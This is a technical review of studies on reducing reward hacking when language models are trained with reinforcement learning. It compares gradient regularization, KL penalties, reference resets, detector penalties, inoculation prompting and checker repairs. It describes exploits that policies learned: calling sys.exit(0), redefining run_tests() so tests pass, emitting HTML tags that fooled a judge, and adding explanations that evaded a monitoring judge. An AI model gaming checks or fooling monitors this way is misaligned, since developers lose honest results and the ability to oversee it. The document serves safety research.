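Gradient regularization is known to favor flat optima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the reward. The paper's theoretical argument shows that, under certain assumptions, small changes to the policy's responses also barely affect the measured reward at these optima. If the true reward also changes slowly between similar responses, then when two similar responses get very different measured rewards, the reward model must have scored at least one of them wrongly. A policy at a flat optimum rarely produces such pairs.

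The paper measures a reward model's error by its Bradley–Terry loss, which is high when the model gives the worse of two responses the higher score. Let P be the probability that two sampled responses lie within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in measured reward. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and K is greater than Lδ, then

excess loss ≥ 2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

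where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10 percent, the excess loss is at least 0.022. (A model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69.)

The bound implies that a reward with many sharp pairs is inaccurate, but a reward with none can also be inaccurate, because a reward model can be wrong by a similar amount on every response the policy writes. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that their method could even cause hacking if the reward has optima that are flat but wrong. They saw no such case and know of no reward with this property. Some coding exploits look like candidates, because a program that calls `sys.exit(0)` should usually keep its reward when the policy changes slightly.

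The other assumptions fit language models poorly. The proof covers policies that choose a point in a continuous space with Gaussian noise, but text is made of discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between responses. The true reward in arithmetic also isn't smooth, since 18 may be right and 19 wrong. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, but concede that a reward for one exact answer might still violate the smoothness assumption.

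They checked the mechanism directly for learned reward models. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's error all fell together late in each phase of training. In a separate run, strong gradient regularization reduced the error below its initial value, while a KL penalty and reference resets did not.

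A simplified example shows what the penalty could do to a rare exploit. Suppose one parameter controls the hack rate p, the exploit earns a reward of 1, and all other responses earn 0. Raising the parameter by 1 multiplies the exploit's odds by e^k, so k measures how steeply the reward rises toward the exploit. The gradient is k·p(1 − p), and the penalty multiplies the speed of learning by

1 − γk² · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

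The penalty slows learning of the exploit until the hack rate reaches 50 percent and speeds it up after that. If γk² is 8, learning slows by at most 77 percent and the exploit still takes over. If γk² is 20, the hack rate stalls at about 6 percent. The same formula applies to an honest solution, so the method helps only if the exploit is steeper than the honest alternative.

### The same problems under two rewards

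Ackermann and colleagues ran their main comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, using the Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained with a GRPO variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, and made one update per batch.

The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting. It was only nearly exact, because a wrong whole number in perfect format earned 3 of the 5 points. In the other condition, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct replaced the correctness check. This judge scored correctness from the problem, the right answer and the policy's response, and the program rescaled the score to between 0 and 2. The formatting points stayed the same.

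The table gives accuracy on test problems. The 0.5B results are means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Training | 0.5B, rules | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, rules | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 24.2 ± 1.7% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 41.0 ± 2.8% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

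With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger 1.5B model. With the judge's reward, it raised accuracy by 3.5 and 53.6 points, respectively. A developer who chose settings for the 1.5B model using the rule-based reward would have had a slight reason to drop the penalty. But training that model against the judge without the penalty left it far less accurate than before.

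The penalty's harm under the rules and its benefit under the judge are each well supported in only one of the two models. With the penalty, the 0.5B model clearly does worse under the rules, but its gain under the judge is smaller than the standard deviation of its unregularized runs. The 1.5B model does far better under the judge and only negligibly worse under the rules, but the paper reports no variation between seeds for either result. Gradient regularization did best in all four columns, and for the 0.5B model its lead is much larger than the variation between seeds.

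These figures are true accuracies, not hack rates. In the unregularized 0.5B run, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the policy began writing unnecessary brackets and new HTML tags that fooled the judge. That is good evidence of hacking, but accuracy can also be low because some responses reach the right number and fail to put it in the required place. Such formatting errors probably explain much of the smaller model's low starting accuracy of 3.0 percent.

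The comparison also put the KL penalty at a disadvantage. Ackermann and colleagues took β = 0.05 from earlier experiments without tuning it for GSM8K. They tried two learning rates without regularization and with gradient regularization, but report no such search for the KL penalty. Gradient regularization did better at the higher rate, which might account for some of its lead under the rules. The higher rate is a less likely explanation under the judge, because higher learning rates increased hacking in Li and colleagues' multiplication environment.

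The KL penalty probably lowered accuracy by slowing learning. The best policy under the penalty can't explain the loss, because with β at 0.05, a reward gap of 2 points allows the odds of a correct answer to rise by a factor of e^40. An implementation error may also have contributed, since the training code used TRL, one of the libraries whose KL gradient *A Comedy of Estimators* criticizes.

Gradient regularization still led when Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each method. They trained policies against learned reward models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The 3-billion-parameter policy won 59.2 percent of comparisons with reference answers when trained with gradient regularization, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with neither. For two smaller policies, gradient regularization led the KL penalty by less than 2 percentage points.

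Other researchers have found a KL penalty useful with automatically checked rewards, but *Scaling Up RL* used a β of 0.0001, 500 times smaller than in the GSM8K runs. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) argue that removing the penalty lets a policy overfit sparse rewards on mathematics. They keep it but reweight the reference distribution toward responses that the policy seldom explores. The weights don't depend on the reward, so with a gameable reward the reweighting could favor rare exploits along with rare solutions.

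Gradient regularization also seems to have changed what the policy learned under rule-based rewards. On GSM8K, the regularized 0.5B model earned slightly fewer formatting points but got more answers right. On the harder MATH problems, the 1.5B model reached 57.6 percent with regularization and 54.8 percent without. After step 250, the unregularized model improved only on the easiest fifth of the questions and got slightly worse on the rest. Ackermann and colleagues also call this a form of reward hacking, but the policy earned its correctness points on the easy questions by solving them, so this part of the result involves no exploit.

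### Independent tests

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested gradient regularization and SAM against a different exploit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on math problems with a loophole in the prompt, and measured true reward with the loophole removed.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
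|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

Both methods delayed the fall in true reward but did not prevent it. If training had stopped after one pass, gradient regularization would have appeared to double the true reward.

Several differences could explain why gradient regularization failed here after working against the judge. Deng, Huang and colleagues used twice the learning rate, and they don't give the strength of the regularization. The loophole may also be a flat but wrong optimum, though they did not test this. Their results come from a preliminary workshop paper that uses the two methods as baselines for a new one.

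The new method restricts updates to directions learned from a short period of supervised training on clean data. Its true reward was still above 0.5 after two passes, or about 190 steps given the paper's batch sizes. But two of the three versions avoided hacking only until about step 200, so they too may only have delayed it.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) first titled their paper *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The later version replaces "Prevents" with "Mitigates", which fits the independent test better.

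When answers are checked and no loophole has been planted, flatter optima seem to preserve variety in a model's solutions. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) applied SAM at regular intervals during GRPO training on mathematics. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy in a single attempt was 15.2 percent with SAM and 15.6 percent without it, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was 67.3 percent with SAM and 64.8 percent without it. The confidence intervals overlap, but the share solved within 256 attempts improved in all six combinations of two models and three algorithms.

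Kim and colleagues also found that SAM left more probability on rare correct answers. In their analysis, a correct answer is any answer with a reward of 1, so an exploit that passes the checker counts as correct. If the finding carries over to gameable rewards, SAM would help preserve either honest solutions or exploits, whichever are rarer. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction, which resembles the one for an entropy bonus.

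### Gradient norm as a warning sign

In the unregularized 0.5B run against the judge, the gradient norm rose as hacking began. A rising norm would be a convenient warning sign, because the norm is available at every step and requires no measure of true performance.

However, a spike in the gradient norm can occur whether the policy is learning a hack or an honest solution. In the one-parameter example, the gradient is 0.0099k at a hack rate of 1 percent, 0.25k at 50 percent and 0.0099k again at 99 percent. It is largest halfway through the change in behavior and low again once the policy hacks almost every time, so a late check would find nothing unusual.

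The gradient norm also spikes for reasons other than reward hacking. It rose after every reference reset in Ackermann and colleagues' summarization runs. Gradients also surged in the failure that *LongCat-Next* traced to numerical mismatch. They exploded when Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model without clipping on random rewards, which offered no exploit to learn.

If the reward falls while the gradient norm spikes, that suggests instability, but if the reward is rising, the spike could reflect either hacking or real progress. The norm is an even weaker signal of hacking in a run with gradient regularization, which lowers it directly whether or not the policy is hacking.

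### Reference resets

A reference reset replaces the reference model in a KL penalty with a copy of the current policy. The divergence drops to zero, and the penalty then penalizes the policy for moving away from that copy.

*Scaling Up RL* resets the reference model during training because the KL term can come to dominate the loss and leave little room for further learning. The team did this after sudden rises in divergence or falls in validation scores. Coding performance recovered from a sharp decline after one reset, but the team had also cleared the optimizer's stored state, so either change could have caused the recovery. They did not measure reward hacking.

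If an oversized KL term were the whole problem, a smaller β should work as well. After k rounds of training, each ending at its best policy and followed by a reset, the result is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β)

which is also the best policy for a single run with the penalty β/k. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on the summarization task, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. They compared β = 0.3 with resets every 200 steps to β = 0.06 without resets. By step 1,200 the two runs should have had similar optima, and their training rewards were indeed similar, but the gold score was much higher with resets. None of the fixed values of β they tried matched the resets, and neither did lowering β in stages.

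With resets, the 1-billion-parameter model won 78.1 percent of comparisons with reference summaries, up from 62.2 percent with an ordinary KL penalty. Two other models gained 8 and 16 points, but a fourth, which already won 82.5 percent, gained nothing. On AlpacaFarm, resets did slightly worse than the ordinary penalty for two of the three model sizes.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatness. Once the reward levels off, further training lowers the gradient norm, so the next round starts where the reward model is more accurate. They also mention that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, which a weaker penalty toward the original model (a lower β) does not. The experiments show that a lower β can't fully explain the benefit, but they don't separate the effect of flatness from that of staying near the good region.

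Resets could worsen reward hacking once it has begun. Suppose an exploit grows from 0.1 to 10 percent of responses before a reset. The penalty pulls the exploit's probability back toward 0.1 percent until the reset, but toward 10 percent afterwards, which makes the exploit harder to remove even if the developer repairs the reward. Triggering resets after sudden rises in divergence adds to this risk, because a spreading exploit can cause such a rise. Developers could reduce the risk by checking a sample of rollouts for exploits before each reset and returning to an earlier copy of the policy if they find any.

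## Reducing hacking by changing the reward signal

If reward hacking and instability are separate problems, a developer should be able to reduce hacking by changing the reward, without adjusting the optimizer's settings or destabilizing training. In experiments on small coding models, changes to the reward reduced hacking substantially, in some cases almost to zero. But strong penalties sometimes caused collapse, and in one very small model, how much it helped to repair the checker depended on the learning rate.

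### Penalizing or excluding flagged rollouts

*Steering RL Training* compares several interventions on Qwen3-4B, with three runs of each. The model solves LeetCode problems and can cheat by defining its own run_tests() function, the same loophole as in SimHack. A program earns 3 points for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for correct formatting. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of responses. After 200 steps of GRPO with no intervention, it hacked on about 79 percent of test problems. On another 14 percent, it solved the problem but also defined its own run_tests().

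Two of the interventions use a detector that flags rollouts as hacks. One, a penalty, subtracts 3 points from the reward of each flagged rollout, which cancels the reward for passing. The other, screening, excludes flagged rollouts from the update.

With a perfect detector, which ran each program against the real tests, the final hack rate was about 0 percent with the penalty and 0.9 percent with screening. Both methods produced models that solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, and it could be due to chance, because their significance test compared scores problem by problem and so does not capture the variation between runs.

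Detector errors affected both hacking and coding ability. Models trained with more accurate detectors were better at coding by the end, with a correlation of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems, probably because penalizing a program that didn't hack also discourages whatever was good about it. But four screening runs ended with a hack rate above 20 percent, compared with one penalty run.

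A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose the detector labels each response correctly with probability a, and its errors are random. With a penalty of P points, an exploit earns 3.5 − aP on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns 0.5 + 3s − (1 − a)P. The exploit therefore pays better when

s < 1 − (2a − 1)P/3

The table gives the solve rate below which hacking still pays.

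| Detector accuracy | P = 3 | P = 4 | P = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 70% | 60% | 47% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model initially solved the training problems about 20 percent of the time on average, so with a penalty of 3 and a 90 percent accurate detector, hacking still brought more reward on average than an honest attempt on many of them. The model learned to hack in one of the three runs with these settings, which brought the average hack rate to 15 percent. The researchers suggest that a penalty of 4 would probably have prevented this, but warn that it would also punish wrongly flagged programs more heavily.

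### Detectors that the policy learns to fool

The calculation assumes random errors, but a real detector makes consistent ones, which a policy can exploit. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) extended the benchmark to ten runs per setting and 400 steps. It penalized rollouts flagged by a probe, which reads the model's internal activations, or by a larger language model acting as a judge. The policy still learned to hack in most of these runs.

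The judge classified about 86 percent of sample responses correctly before training, but it prevented hacking no better than a simulated detector with 70 percent accuracy and random errors. During training against the judge, the share of hacks followed by an explanation of the code rose to 29 percent, compared with 5 percent in runs without a detector. The judge was slightly less likely to catch hacks with such explanations. Adding a detector to the reward therefore creates a second proxy that the policy can exploit.

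Probes did better in the earlier benchmark, where the hack rate was 0 percent in the three runs with a probe and a penalty. But the researchers trained that probe on hacks from the same environment, whereas Wong and colleagues trained theirs on examples of deception unrelated to coding. The second approach is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't yet know what the exploit looks like.

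Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every successful hack, but four of ten runs still learned to hack. Their detector flagged a program only if it passed the rewritten tests and failed the real ones. A correct program that also rewrote run_tests() therefore kept its full reward, and training reinforced the rewriting along with the solution. A detector that flagged every rewritten test function would probably have worked better. The hack rate with screening may have been low in the earlier benchmark because its runs were shorter or it used fewer seeds.

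*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper on the same coding environment and a medical one, reports that the best interventions matched training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. Wong and colleagues, who used more runs and a third environment, conclude more cautiously that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

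### When a penalty causes collapse

Only 12 of the 670 runs in the study by Wong and colleagues collapsed. In these runs, the model stopped solving problems and wrote empty programs, long stretches of blank space or garbled text, and entropy fell sharply. But 40 percent of runs collapsed with the strongest penalty, which rose in proportion to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer.

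The usual cause was that most responses to a prompt received a penalty, including many honest ones, while a few worthless responses escaped it. For example, suppose all 16 programs for a prompt are wrong. Without a detector, each earns 0.5 points for formatting, so every advantage is zero. If a detector gives 15 of them a score of 0.3, and the penalty is six times the score, those 15 fall to −1.3 points. The last one returns its input and scores zero, so it keeps its 0.5 points and gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as if it were the only correct program.

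Part of this comes from an optimizer setting, GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the worthless program's advantage would be 1.69, compared with 2.81 for a single correct answer when no other program is penalized. Leaving out the division might therefore allow stronger penalties before training collapses, though Wong and colleagues used it in all their runs.

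Screening can destabilize training in a different way. In one run of the earlier benchmark, a probe flagged more than half of all rollouts, so the few hacks it missed made up a large part of each update. Hacking became dominant within a few steps. Dynamic sampling could refill the batch, but it might make the problem worse by selecting groups in which an undetected hack is the only success.

### Inoculation prompting

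In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a system prompt during training that asks for the unwanted behavior or presents it as acceptable, then removes the prompt after training. The aim is for the model to learn to hack when told to, rather than in general. The method requires no detector, and it is not meant to lower the hack rate during training.

*Steering RL Training* tested several such prompts. One told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests, and another described the loophole. Results varied greatly between runs. Once the prompt was removed, some models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost as much as if they had been trained without it. Combining the two prompts protected best against hacking but also reduced coding performance the most. One likely reason is that a policy that cheats throughout training gets little practice at solving problems.

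Inoculation worked more reliably in *Countdown-Code*, where earlier fine-tuning had taught the models to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation and penalties for detected hacks each brought hacking below 20 percent. Inoculation acted faster, but penalties better preserved the models' ability to solve the puzzles.

### Advantage modification

Wu and Tang, in *From Rebound to Remedy*, propose a method called advantage modification, which lowers the advantage of rollouts that look like hacking inside the model. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed in whether the speaker took a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem. The average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction. For each rollout, the program measures how far the activations point in that direction and converts the result to a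 score z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. (The paper describes reading the activations at the end of the prompt, but these would be identical for every rollout in a group, so it presumably means the end of the response.)

There are two versions. For a rollout with a positive z and an original reward of r, the new rewards are

additive: r − αz

multiplicative: r · (1 − α/(1 + e^(−z)))

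GRPO then calculates advantages from the new rewards as usual. The table gives results for two models after 200 steps with α = 2. The researchers measured hack rates with the loophole open and LeetCode accuracy with it closed.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hack rate | Phi-4-mini, accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
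| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Additive version | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative version | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole, no intervention | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The multiplicative version recovered most of the lost accuracy, but both models still hacked far more than those trained without the loophole. In another test, on Qwen3-4B, the multiplicative version lowered the hack rate from 79.0 to 18.1 percent and raised accuracy from 11.5 to 20.1 percent.

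The difference in formulas may explain why the multiplicative version worked better. A successful hack earns 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. Suppose all hacks in a group have the same score and all other responses share a lower one. If half the group hacks, each hack has a z of 1, and the additive version lowers its reward to 1.5, still above that of a failure. The additive version makes a hack's reward lower than a failure's only when hacks are less than about 31 percent of the group, so it weakens as the exploit spreads. The multiplicative version gives a negative reward to any rollout with a positive z.

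The strength α matters for the same reason. Under the multiplicative version, a hack with z = 1 scores 0.94 points at α = 1, which is still higher than a failure scores, but −1.6 at α = 2. In the experiments on Phi-4-mini, raising α from 1 to 2 cut the hack rate from 84.0 to 24.9 percent, and larger values helped little.

The formula treats a correct program the same way if its shortcut score is above average. This did little harm when there was no loophole. Phi-4-mini's accuracy was 15.0 percent with the multiplicative version and 15.2 percent without it.

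Hacking also depended on how much honest reward was available. Wu and Tang limited the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, and hacking took over sooner under tighter limits. Wong and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the difficulty of the problems. Without a detector, all runs on their hardest set learned to hack, compared with 60 percent on the easiest. Extending the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so easier problems seem to have done more than delay hacking.

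### Two checker repairs at two learning rates

A developer can also repair the checker. Li and colleagues compared two repairs in their multiplication environment, where the checker originally accepted two wrong answers on every prompt, one shared across all prompts and one specific to that prompt. The first repair made the checker reject the shared answer, and the second made it reject all the prompt-specific ones. Both repairs therefore removed the same number of wrong acceptances, one per prompt.

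At a learning rate of 0.001, true accuracy after training was 98.7 percent with the shared answer removed and 90.9 percent with the prompt-specific answers removed, a gap of 8 points (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 13). At 0.003, the gap was 38 points (22 to 55). Given these intervals, which are based on ten seeds, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The larger gap probably arises because prompts share parameters, so reinforcing a wrong answer on one prompt also reinforces it on others that accept it. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt had a gap of only 6 points. A gap of that size would account for most of the gap at the lower learning rate but fall about 32 points short of the gap at the higher one.

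The choice of reward repair made almost five times as much difference at the higher learning rate as at the lower one, so the effects of reward repairs and optimizer settings were not fully separable. A developer watching the training reward would not have noticed this, because the reward ended at 0.973 or above in every condition.

Removing the shared answer was better on average at both learning rates, so the learning rate affected how much the choice of repair mattered, but not which repair was better. The experiment used only a tiny model with two-digit answers. The learning rate is also not one of the four stabilizers, although lowering it is a common way to prevent collapse.

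### How far the two problems can be separated

These studies provide little direct evidence about stabilizers. Wong and colleagues chose their optimizer settings for coding performance and then kept them fixed, with β at 0.001. Wu and Tang kept β and the learning rate the same in all the conditions they compared. Li and colleagues varied the KL penalty, but in a separate experiment without the two repairs. None of the three tested whether a reward fix works better or worse with a different clipping range, entropy bonus or off-policy correction.

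Given these results, developers still have good reason to start with the reward. Changing it could greatly reduce hacking at fixed optimizer settings, and most runs remained stable. Fixing the reward also removes the incentive to hack, which the small KL penalties and entropy bonuses in earlier experiments left almost intact. Developers who find a loophole they can close have little to gain from adjusting ε_high first.

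The argument against fully separating reward fixes from optimizer settings is that a reward fix works through the optimizer. A penalty strong enough to stop hacking can cause collapse, and how much a repaired checker helps can depend on the learning rate. A detector or penalty chosen under one set of optimizer settings therefore needs retesting if those settings change. The effect of a KL penalty can also depend on the reward, since Ackermann and colleagues found that the same penalty lowered accuracy with a rule-based reward and raised it with a judge.
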